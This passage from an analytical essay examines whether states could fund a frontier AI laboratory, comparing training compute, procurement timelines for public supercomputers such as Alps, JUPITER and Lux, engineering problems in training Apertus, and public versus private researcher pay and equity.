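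OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Even if GPT-4.5 used only an eighth of that estimate, growth in compute would still predict 2.2 of the 2.5 improvement.

A bigger problem affects the check that the researchers ran to address such doubts. They repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period, with a score of 73%. They gave V3's compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the rule of thumb gives for all 671 billion of its parameters. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and activates only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation should be

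6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is 18 times less. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so compute grew only fourfold between the two models. At the study's own β, that accounts for roughly 0.5 of the 1.8 improvement in log-odds, or about a quarter. For the best open models of that period, better methods seem to have mattered more than compute. Mertens and colleagues also tried a second benchmark, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and again found compute to be the largest influence at the frontier, but they calculated compute there in the same way.

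The data also end in March 2025, before reasoning models became dominant at the frontier. The study leaves out ten early reasoning models because nobody outside the companies knew how much computation they used while reasoning. Including them somewhat reduced the estimated effect of training compute on frontier progress, but it was still the largest influence.

Since then, the size of the final training run has become a poorer guide to a model's quality. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is the better model. Yet OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. More of it went to experiments and reinforcement learning, which the rule of thumb doesn't count.

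The first premise is therefore more plausible if it refers to all the compute a laboratory uses for research and training, not just the final run, although no one has tested that version as carefully. The companies clearly believe it. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing describes its models as dependent on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Prospectuses list even unlikely risks, but few companies would plan to spend that much on something they thought was optional.

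### The compute behind Apertus

The Swiss public model Apertus shows how far behind a state-funded laboratory can be. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, report that the team trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips at once. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

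The total number of operations for Apertus is consistent with the reported training time of about 6 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). Dividing the total by this time gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. That is around 29% of the peak speed of the chips in the Swiss supercomputer Alps, which is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume between 15% and 35% for pre-training on similar chips.

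Denain and Wu also assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At those prices, the Apertus run would have cost between $9 million and $18 million.

The largest known training run is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Apertus came out two months later and used one-eightieth as much compute. Under the equation, if a model scores 50%, one trained with 80 times as much compute would score 82%, or 71% with the weaker effect found among large models. The leading companies no longer publish their compute figures, but informal estimates for the biggest models of 2026 are a little above 10²⁷ FLOP, around 200 times the Apertus run.

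The gap has grown because frontier developers have increased their training compute faster than state-funded laboratories have. In 2023, training Abu Dhabi's Falcon-180B took about a fifth of the compute usually estimated for GPT-4. Two years later, Apertus took less than twice as much as Falcon-180B. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

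### What private developers spend

The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. A laboratory first tries out ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total research and development spending on compute at three companies, using stock-market filings for two of them. Final runs accounted for about 10% of that spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.AI and 23% at MiniMax. The error ranges are wide, but at all three companies most of the spending went to other development work.

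The Swiss AI Initiative's allocation of ten million GPU-hours would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the same rental prices. The table compares this amount with private developers' spending.

| Developer | Period | What the money covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2025 to 2028 | Allocated time on Alps | $15–30 million (market value) |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | Research and development compute | $141 million |
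| Z.AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | Research and development compute | $216 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Research and development compute | About $5 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Research and development compute | About $9 billion |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | All compute and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion |
| OpenAI | 2026 | All compute | About $50 billion |

The last two rows include the cost of answering users' requests, which a public laboratory with few users would not pay. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and developing models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Even half of OpenAI's 2026 budget is about a thousand times the value of the Swiss allocation, which covers four years.

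Chip counts show a similar gap. Epoch AI measures each company's capacity by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though the DeepMind figure could be off by more than half a million either way. Apertus used 4,096 of the chips in Alps, which are close to an H100 in speed.

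Spending is also growing fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and now spends more than that every week. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing.

The second premise is plainly true for Switzerland, and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models have taken no more compute than Apertus.

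### DeepSeek trained a better model with less

The size of the final training run does not explain why Apertus 70B is weaker than DeepSeek-V3. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half as much as Apertus. V3 came out nine months earlier and was among the strongest models in the world at the time, while Apertus has never been close to the frontier.

Defenders of the compute explanation can reply that the final training run was only a small part of the cost. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's training at about $5.6 million and noted that this excluded all earlier research and experiments. If final runs made up 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as at the other three companies, the full cost was roughly $25 million to $60 million. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the American export limits began, so its researchers had plenty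 of compute for experiments.

DeepSeek's sixty million dollars of compute is twice the top estimate for Apertus's Swiss allocation, but most rich countries could easily afford it. A twofold shortage of compute can't explain why Apertus trails DeepSeek, though a hundredfold shortage may explain why it trails OpenAI.

Part of the difference comes from how the Swiss team used its compute. Around 40% of the pre-training text was in languages other than English, with 1,811 languages covered in all. The team also excluded documents whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them. A laboratory seeking only high scores on English and Chinese tests would have done neither. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that their changes to the design and training method made small test models 30–40% more efficient, but Mertens and colleagues credit the Qwen team with a sevenfold advantage over small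 developers. DeepSeek's true factor must also be well above the study's figure of 2.3, because the study greatly overstates the compute used for V3.

DeepSeek also benefited from following others. A laboratory behind the frontier can avoid many expensive failures by reading what the leaders publish, or just by learning that an approach works. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models this way. Denain and Wu reason that followers need fewer experiments and should therefore spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.AI does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and a public laboratory that promises to respect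 data owners' wishes would find it hard to ignore those restrictions.

DeepSeek's example shows that a laboratory can be much better than today's public ones on a budget that most governments could afford. DeepSeek still trails the best American models, so its example does not show that a laboratory can lead without enormous compute. Compute becomes the main limit on a laboratory with that kind of budget only after the laboratory has learned to use what it has about as well as DeepSeek does.

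### Are Europe's public machines large enough?

Some advocates of public AI in Europe argue that the continent already owns enough computing power to train a large model. Calculations partly support this claim. JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany, is Europe's largest public supercomputer and has about 24,000 chips of the type used in Alps. If they ran as efficiently as the chips in Alps did when training Apertus, JUPITER could perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in under a week, or complete a run of 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, almost nine times the compute used to train Apertus.

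Europe's public supercomputers are big enough to train a good model but far too small to compete for the lead. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take JUPITER more than two years, even if the machine ran no experiments and no other scientists used it. At the current rate of growth, the compute used for frontier training runs would have increased about 40-fold by then. If JUPITER were shared, a laboratory with a tenth of it would have fewer chips than the Apertus team had at its peak.

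### What a state would have to pay

Renting enough chips for one training run the size of Grok 4's would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion at the prices and efficiency used above. This estimate is probably too low, because reinforcement learning, which made up a large part of Grok 4's training, uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. If the final run is again 10% to 23% of the total, the full cost including research would be between $3 billion and $15 billion. Newer chips would lower the cost, since performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year, but the resulting model would only match the frontier of mid-2025.

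Competing at the current frontier costs more. Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, and OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If about half of each company's spending goes to developing models, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, a state would need roughly $20 billion to $25 billion a year for compute alone. This range is uncertain because Anthropic's split is unknown and OpenAI's may have changed.

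That sum is two or three times the annual budget of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, which pays for much of the work at the American national laboratories. It is also around a fifth of the Swiss federal government's annual spending, so Switzerland will not pay it. The United States, China or the European Union could afford it, and so could Abu Dhabi, by setting aside about 2% of its sovereign wealth funds' assets each year. If these governments' laboratories lack money for compute, it is because the governments have chosen not to provide it.

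Even with enough money, a state could not get the chips at once. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. If training compute at the frontier kept growing fivefold each year, it would be 25 times larger by the time the data center opened. A state could rent computing power sooner, if American export rules allowed it. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a new customer could in principle outbid other users for some of the rest.

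A government that bought compute at short notice would pay a premium. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute booked at short notice, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A government could also sign long contracts, and can usually borrow more cheaply than a company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that even for Anthropic, raising the money is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

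A state content to stay a year or two behind would pay far less. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress alone cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between 2023 and late 2024. Chips also got cheaper over that period. Z.AI's $216 million is a better guide to the cost of this strategy than OpenAI's billions, although Z.AI's filing leaves out the hardware it owns.

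The cost of training a leading model has been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, $20 billion to $25 billion in 2026 would become $70 billion to $90 billion in 2027. Growth this fast can't continue for long, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and the leading companies can't increase their share of it forever. But while it lasts, a state that fixed its budget at $25 billion a year would be short of compute again by the second year.

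## Procurement delays and shared supercomputers

A government that has decided to pay for compute can lose time in three ways before it has a machine that can train a model. The legislature or ministry may take years to approve the money. Choosing a supplier and building the machine takes longer still. Most public supercomputers are designed for scientific simulation, such as climate modeling, so engineers then have to adapt them to train large language models.

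### From approval to opening day

Getting approval for a shared supercomputer can take longer than building it. In 2018 the US National Science Foundation funded Frontera, a supercomputer at the University of Texas, and planning for a much faster successor, Horizon. The foundation did not announce the money to build Horizon until July 2024. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that the machine opened to its first users 28 months later.

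Choosing a supplier can also be slow. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, selected Finland in December 2024 to host a machine called LUMI-AI. EuroHPC took almost 21 months to choose a company to build it, under a €387 million contract (Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*).

| Machine | Starting point | In use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
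| Alps, Switzerland | Plan and suppliers announced, April 2021 | Official opening, September 2024 | 41 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC chose the site, June 2022 | Official opening, September 2025 | 39 months |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | Government chose the site, September 2023 | Full machine opened, July 2025 | 22 months |
| OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | Construction began, June 2024 | First training work, mid-2025 | About 12 months |
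| xAI's Colossus, Memphis | Work began, spring 2024 | First 100,000 chips ready, summer 2024 | 4 months |

The table somewhat exaggerates the private advantage. The dates for JUPITER and Isambard-AI include the time spent choosing a supplier, while those for the companies start with construction. Only the first part of the Abilene site was ready after a year, and Alps had users months before its official opening. xAI moved into an empty factory and powered it partly with gas turbines, which environmental groups said lacked the required air permits. Even so, Colossus had four times as many chips as JUPITER and took far less time.

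Procurement law accounts for less of the delay than people often assume. The EU's procurement directive requires most public buyers to give bidders at least 35 days in an open tender, then wait at least ten days between choosing a winner and signing. In the United States, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide and whose review usually freezes the contract. These periods add up to months, not years. EuroHPC, which has its own purchasing rules, opened the tender for JUPITER in January 2023 and signed the contract that October. Delivery and construction took another 23 months.

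### What a late machine costs

Nvidia brings out a new generation of AI chips roughly every two years. With performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, one generation is worth a factor of about

1.49² ≈ 2.2

If a laboratory pays the original price for chips that are one generation behind when its supercomputer opens, it gets about 45% of the computing power that the same money would buy that day. JUPITER came close to this. It uses Nvidia's Hopper chips, and when it opened, Nvidia had been selling the next generation, Blackwell, for more than half a year.

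A public buyer can avoid some of this loss by ordering chips before they go on sale. The Swiss did so in 2021, when they chose an Nvidia processor about two years before its release. Their Alps supercomputer therefore opened with chips that were still current. But a buyer who orders this early has to wait for the chipmaker.

Companies have a stronger reason to hurry. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. They calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual US electricity price to open a year sooner. Investors bear these losses, and a public laboratory without customers has no equivalent. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left a national computing center for Microsoft, says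 that if a public supercomputer is six to twelve months late, some scientists wait longer for their largest simulations, while in the AI industry there are "fortunes being made on lead times measured in months".

### Training Apertus on a machine built for many sciences

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) is an unusually frank account of adapting a public supercomputer to train a language model, Apertus. It was written mostly by staff at CSCS, the Swiss computing center that runs Alps. The main part of the machine has 10,752 Nvidia GPUs in 2,688 nodes, or separate four-GPU computers. Software divides the nodes among conventional simulation, weather and climate research, and machine learning. Training Apertus used up to 4,096 of the GPUs at once.

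The first problems came while the team was preparing the training data. To find out which websites had opted out of AI training, the team's programs fetched files from a very large number of sites, and internet providers' systems flagged the traffic as a possible attack. If the providers had blocked the center's addresses, every other project on Alps could have lost access to outside services. Converting the text into tokens then put so much load on the shared storage that other users had trouble reaching their files.

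Large-scale training began in March 2025. Its speed varied widely between runs, even with the same model and settings, and the engineers traced much of this variation to storage. The training program constantly read text from a disk system shared by all Alps users, so it slowed down whenever an unrelated project read or wrote heavily. The engineers moved the text to faster flash storage. They kept the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model for restarting after a crash, on ordinary disks, which handle large files well.

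Nodes also crashed frequently during long runs because the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had a race condition, a bug that made it fail when two operations happened in the wrong order. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps didn't include it. To fix this quickly, the engineers put their own corrected version of the faulty function into the Nvidia driver. A laboratory with a machine to itself could probably have updated the kernel sooner, because it would not have had to check the new version against other people's software.

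Other faults came from the chips' unusual design, in which the processor and the GPU share memory. The operating system sometimes filled the GPU's memory with copies of recently used files and failed to clear them, so jobs ran out of memory unpredictably. The engineers deleted these copies before each job and rejected any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory free. They also replaced a faulty Nvidia component that made large jobs almost certain to crash at startup.

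Many of these faults were rare on a small machine and became serious only at scale. During the later reinforcement learning, for example, two processes on the same node sometimes tried to use the same network port. If the chance of this is 0.6% for each node, the chance that it happens somewhere among 256 nodes is

1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁵⁶ ≈ 79%

Coles and colleagues report almost exactly these figures, 0.6% at small scale and roughly 78% on 256 nodes. Testing on a few nodes would usually have missed the problem.

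Once the runs were stable, communication between the GPUs became the main limit. GPUs training one model have to keep exchanging corrections to its parameters. Many of these exchanges were small, and each had a fixed delay, so the engineers combined them into fewer, larger ones. Working with the suppliers, they also found a fault in the network software that delayed control messages when traffic was heavy.

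After these changes, the 70-billion-parameter model trained at about 723 tokens per second per GPU, with a scaling efficiency of around 80% on 4,096 GPUs, so they did as much work as about 3,300 would have if adding more never slowed the others down.

At that speed, 15 trillion tokens should take about 5.8 million GPU-hours, and the production run took just over 6 million. The crashes and slow periods therefore seem to have wasted little GPU time in that run. They took a greater toll on staff effort and calendar time. Running without a break, 4,096 GPUs would complete six million GPU-hours in two months, but the run lasted about three, partly because the team couldn't always get that many GPUs. Other high-priority projects, including work for a supercomputing prize, sometimes occupied most of Alps, and a storm interrupted the lake-water cooling. The core of the project took eight months from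 preparation to release.

### The second campaign

Many of these look like problems that a laboratory faces only once. Apertus 1.5 is a good test of this because it was trained a year later on the same machine by many of the same people.

Xu and colleagues report about 750 tokens per second per GPU for the larger model on 1,024 GPUs. This is similar to the first campaign, although the model now processed passages twice as long and had a larger vocabulary. Doubling the number of GPUs kept about 90% of the efficiency. When training slowed about tenfold after restarting from a checkpoint, the engineers' earlier experience with a similar fault helped them find the cause. A network feature that the supplier had repaired during the first campaign prevented another slowdown. Every job now began with an automatic check for faulty nodes.

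The team repeated other mistakes. It put training text on a backed-up disk system, found that the backups slowed training, and moved the text to flash storage, much as it had the year before. CSCS had changed its procedures after the scare over web traffic, but this time the downloads got one of the center's shared internet addresses blacklisted. An automatic cleanup on Alps deleted part of the prepared text, and the team had to regenerate it.

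Apertus also had to share the Alps supercomputer. For about two weeks, it could train only at night and on weekends because another project needed the whole machine. Later, the 70-billion-parameter run stopped before it had used all its image and audio data, because its nodes were going to the next Apertus model. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason why the larger model understands images and audio little better than the small one. Moving nodes from one Apertus model to another suggests that the team was short of compute as well as sharing a machine.

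### Do private laboratories lose as much time?

Private developers also have trouble with large machines. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. That is about one interruption every three hours, or one per 46,000 GPU-hours.

The larger Apertus 1.5 model stopped and restarted about three times as often per GPU-hour. Its three main training stages took 1.5 million GPU-hours in 101 separate stretches, or one for every 15,000 GPU-hours. This count includes planned stops when a time slot on Alps ended, so it partly measures the effect of sharing the machine.

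Meta's engineers still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. For the larger Apertus 1.5 model, the figure was about 70%, excluding the hours when the team was waiting for its next slot. The rest went to starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures. Meta had already trained several large models and had far more engineers, so experience and staffing probably explain some of the difference.

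The wasted time matters less than the shortage of chips. Raising the useful share of GPU-hours from 70% to 90% would have given Apertus about 29% more training. Under the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to test scores, this would raise a score of 50% to about 52%. The 80-fold increase in training needed to match Grok 4 would raise it to 82%.

### Can a government waive its purchasing rules?

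Governments have legal ways to buy quickly. US law lists seven circumstances in which a federal agency can buy without full competition, including urgent need. Some agencies can also sign "other transactions", agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules that Congress first allowed for NASA in 1958. The Defense Department used one in June 2025 to award OpenAI up to $200 million for prototype AI tools. The EU procurement directive exempts contracts where an ordinary tender could not protect a country's essential security interests. A government that wanted a nationalized frontier laboratory would probably justify it on security grounds.

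Two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee allow a rough comparison between the faster route and traditional procurement. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) announced both on the same day in October 2025, and AMD is supplying the chips for both. The department said a new kind of partnership would let it build the first, Lux, "at record speeds" and open it in early 2026. The second, Discovery, is going through the traditional procurement process and should arrive in 2028, according to MeriTalk. Oak Ridge had invited bids for Discovery in the summer of 2024.

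Lux arrived quickly, though later than promised. It first appeared on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers in November 2026, at number 14 (Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported that it was live the same month. That was about 13 months after the announcement, while OLCF, Oak Ridge's computing center, had promised it within six. Lux is ahead of Discovery partly because it uses chips that AMD was already selling, while Discovery needs ones that were still in development.

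This hardware difference supports Lockwood's argument in *A critique of the call for public AI* that leading public supercomputers are late mainly because first-of-a-kind technology is difficult. Lockwood also argues that the university and company contractors who run American national laboratories can act faster than federal agencies, and would lose this advantage if the government absorbed them. Lockwood works in the AI infrastructure business and has an obvious interest in keeping the work outside government. But the contractors do buy under their own purchasing systems, which the Department of Energy approves, so a nationalized laboratory with the same legal form would start with more freedom than a ministry.

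The laboratory got Lux quickly but has to share it. The laboratory provides the site, the companies pay for the hardware and software, and both sides use the computing power, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. OLCF describes AMD as investing alongside the department, so the government may also be paying part of the cost. A laboratory trying to lead the field would need the whole machine, which a state with enough money could pay for.

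The Department of Energy has made a similar deal with Nvidia and Oracle for Argonne National Laboratory. Of the two main machines planned, Solstice would have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and Equinox 10,000, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. Argonne is also adding three smaller systems through an existing partnership, which can avoid the need to negotiate a new one. The department promised Equinox for the first half of 2026 (Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*). Solstice would provide the computing power of roughly 230,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, about a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

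Money can also move quickly when a government makes AI a priority. The Department of Energy launched $5 billion in initial funding for its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, eight months after the mission was created (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). That is far less than competing at the frontier would cost, and it pays for science rather than a general model.

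Slow purchasing is mostly an avoidable cause of the lag. Isambard-AI and Lux show that public bodies can open large machines in one to two years, about as long as many private data centers take. No public body has yet opened one in four months, as xAI did, or built at the scale of the largest private sites.

A waiver would not produce more chips, though. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that the November 2026 TOP500 had the fewest new systems in the list's 33 years because AI data centers were taking so much of the new hardware. A government would have to outbid those data centers or order suppliers to serve it first.

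### Audit, competition and equal access

Even if lawmakers exempted a public laboratory from ordinary tenders, auditors would still review its spending. If the laboratory paid extra for computing power at short notice, as Anthropic did in 2026, auditors could calculate exactly how much extra it paid but would find it much harder to value the months it gained. The officials in charge would risk more by overpaying than by being late, so they might keep buying slowly even when the law allowed them to hurry. At a company, by contrast, a late data center shows up in the accounts as lost revenue.

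A government can waive open competition for one purchase more easily than it can give it up permanently. A state-funded frontier laboratory would spend tens of billions of dollars on chips every year, from only a few possible suppliers. If it always bought directly from one of them, the others would complain of favoritism, and the laboratory would have no rival bids to show that the price was fair. Private companies also buy from favored suppliers, but they don't have to justify the choice to the losing supplier's elected representative.

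Public laboratories would also still have to share their machines with other users. EuroHPC divides time on its supercomputers between the European Union and the participating countries according to what each has paid, and no single laboratory can take all of it. On Alps, climate scientists have as good a claim to time as the Apertus team, and many small projects want time as well. Private developers also have to divide their chips between serving customers and developing models, but their managers can change the split themselves.

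A government could avoid this conflict by buying the laboratory its own machine, and would have to do so to train a frontier model. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took 6 million GPU-hours, about a quarter of the capacity of the main part of Alps over three months, which left room for other science. At the same efficiency, a training run the size of xAI's Grok 4 would occupy all 10,752 GPUs in that part of Alps for about five years.

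## Pay ceilings and researchers' freedom to decide

A laboratory with enough chips still needs people who can use them well. DeepSeek used about half as much compute as the Swiss Apertus team and trained a much better model, so skill matters even among laboratories with small budgets.

Critics give three reasons why public laboratories lack top researchers. Government salaries are too low. Public employers have no shares to offer, so their staff can't grow rich if the laboratory succeeds. And committees of senior scientists control the computing time, so a talented 27-year-old rarely gets to run a large experiment. A government would need a different remedy for each problem, though people often treat all three as one complaint about bureaucracy.

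### What public and private employers pay

The ordinary American federal pay scale stops at $197,200 in 2026, according to a salary table from the nuclear regulator NRC. The Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) shows that senior scientists' salaries can reach $228,000, and that their total pay, including bonuses, can't exceed the vice president's official salary of $292,300.

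European pay is lower. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. German public universities pay most postdoctoral researchers between just under €60,000 and about €85,000 a year, under grade E13 of the states' collective agreement.

Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 a month per employee in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about $1.28 million a year, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). The figure includes benefits and payroll taxes, so employees receive a little less, but it also averages researchers with the rest of the company's 5,300 staff. OpenAI seems to pay at least as well. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

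| Employer | Annual amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | £45,505–£51,465 | Salary for one post advertised in 2026 |
| German universities, grade E13 | About €60,000–€85,000 | Salary and annual bonus |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | Salary for most technical staff, with a special allowance |
| US government, ordinary scale | Up to $197,200 | Salary |
| US government, senior scientists | Up to $292,300 | Salary and bonuses |
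| Anthropic | About $1.28 million | Average cost per employee, including shares |

The pay gap has widened quickly. Stanford HAI's 2024 brief put average pay at $113,000 for an American computer science professor and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at companies such as Meta, nearly three times as much. The average Anthropic employee now costs the company more than four times a senior federal scientist's maximum pay.

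### What a core team would cost

DeepSeek's papers on its V3 and R1 models each list around 200 contributors, which makes 200 a reasonable size for the core team of a new laboratory. At Anthropic's average cost, that team would need

200 × $1.28 million ≈ $257 million a year

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, or about $39.5 billion at an annual rate. The team would cost 0.65% of that.

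The best researchers cost far more than the average. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, thinks a researcher at the 99th percentile might get 50 times the total pay of one at the 75th. If 20 of the 200 cost $50 million a year each and the rest cost Anthropic's average, the total would be about $1.23 billion. That is 3% of Anthropic's compute spending, and 5% or 6% of the $20 billion to $25 billion a year that a state might need to develop frontier models.

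Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, also says his team's computing costs far exceed its staff costs, according to R&D World.

At private pay levels, a small laboratory would spend more on salaries than on compute. The Swiss AI Initiative's computing time for 2025 to 2028 is worth at most $30 million, and paying 200 people at Anthropic's average would cost more than eight times that in a single year. A laboratory like the one behind Apertus therefore cannot afford private salaries, but they would be a minor expense for a government that had already decided to buy frontier-scale compute.

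A government may still hesitate to pay a researcher ten times what it pays judges, surgeons and the laboratory's own accountants, because they would notice the difference. Some governments have found ways to pay a few specialists more without changing the pay scale for everyone else.

### Exemptions that already exist

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, founded in 2023, that tests advanced AI models. Its technical staff are mostly civil servants, but they earn much more than their grades would normally allow. *Control Red Team*, a 2026 AISI job advertisement, lists a civil-service salary of £74,605 at the highest level, plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The government also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% of the civil-service salary alone, or about £21,600.

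Another AISI advertisement offers the same total pay for a mid-level post, but with a lower base salary and a larger allowance. The institute apparently decides what a researcher should earn and uses the allowance to top up the base salary to that amount, so the civil-service pay scale has little effect except on the pension.

On these terms, AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as research director. AISI's *Careers* now lists both as "former". Two departures are weak evidence of a retention problem, especially since OpenAI lost its chief scientist in 2024. AISI's hiring shows that a government can recruit excellent researchers for less than a fifth of what Anthropic spends on an average employee, at least for work they think is important. But AISI tests models that companies have built, and it offers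 researchers access to several of them before release. A laboratory trying to build better models than theirs could not count on the same access.

American national laboratories have more freedom to set pay than AISI. The contractors that run them set salaries, and federal law limits only how much of each person's pay they can charge to the government. The limit was $671,000 for 2025, more than twice the maximum pay for a federal scientist, and agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. No national laboratory has used this freedom to assemble a team for a frontier language model, so nobody knows how well it would work.

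Lockwood, who prefers the contractor model to direct government employment, expects AI specialists to keep leaving the public sector until it offers not only competitive pay but also a compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

In Abu Dhabi, public laboratories set their own salaries, and employees pay no personal income tax. The emirate has recruited well. MBZUAI, its AI university, hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon. The Technology Innovation Institute has had more trouble keeping people. Many of the people who built its first Falcon models came from LightOn, a small French company that worked with the institute. Three of them, Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, founded the start-up Adaptive ML in 2023. Guilherme Penedo, who led the work on Falcon's training data, moved to Hugging Face, where he built one of the most widely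 used public datasets. The institute lost much of the original Falcon team, which may be one reason its later models fell behind.

Low salaries are therefore a cause that governments can remove. Britain has found a way around its pay scale, the United States already has a legal form with looser pay limits, and Abu Dhabi seems to have no binding ceiling. Something other than pay ceilings has so far kept all three from building a frontier laboratory this way.

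### Shares in the company

Shares are harder to replace. 杨 reports in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (2026) that shares made up $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion in staff costs in the third quarter. Without them, the average employee would still cost about $450,000 a year. Replacing the shares with cash at their accounting value would cost a state about $830,000 per person a year, or $166 million a year for a team of 200.

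But that value is set roughly when the company grants the shares, and much of their appeal is that they may rise. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. After allowing for the new shares sold in three funding rounds, an employee's $1 million of stock would have grown to roughly $12 million in those fourteen months. Sacra also reports that the company arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares in early 2026, so many of them turned gains into cash. Anthropic also matches employees' charitable donations, which cost it $2 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan.

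A government could instead promise large bonuses for success. If it gave 200 people the equivalent of that twelvefold gain, the original $200 million would become $2.4 billion. In a private company, investors who expect future profits pay for most of this by buying the shares, but in a public laboratory taxpayers would pay all of it. The bonuses would probably come due years later, under a government that had not promised them, so researchers would have good reason to doubt they would ever be paid.

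The state could turn the laboratory into a company and sell a minority stake to give its shares a market price. But investors would pay a high price only if they expected the company to pursue profits, and a government that interfered with this would reduce its own employees' pay. Shares can also give employees some power. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders will receive a special class of stock with votes on certain limited matters. A ministry could hardly give its staff votes on matters for which it answers to parliament.

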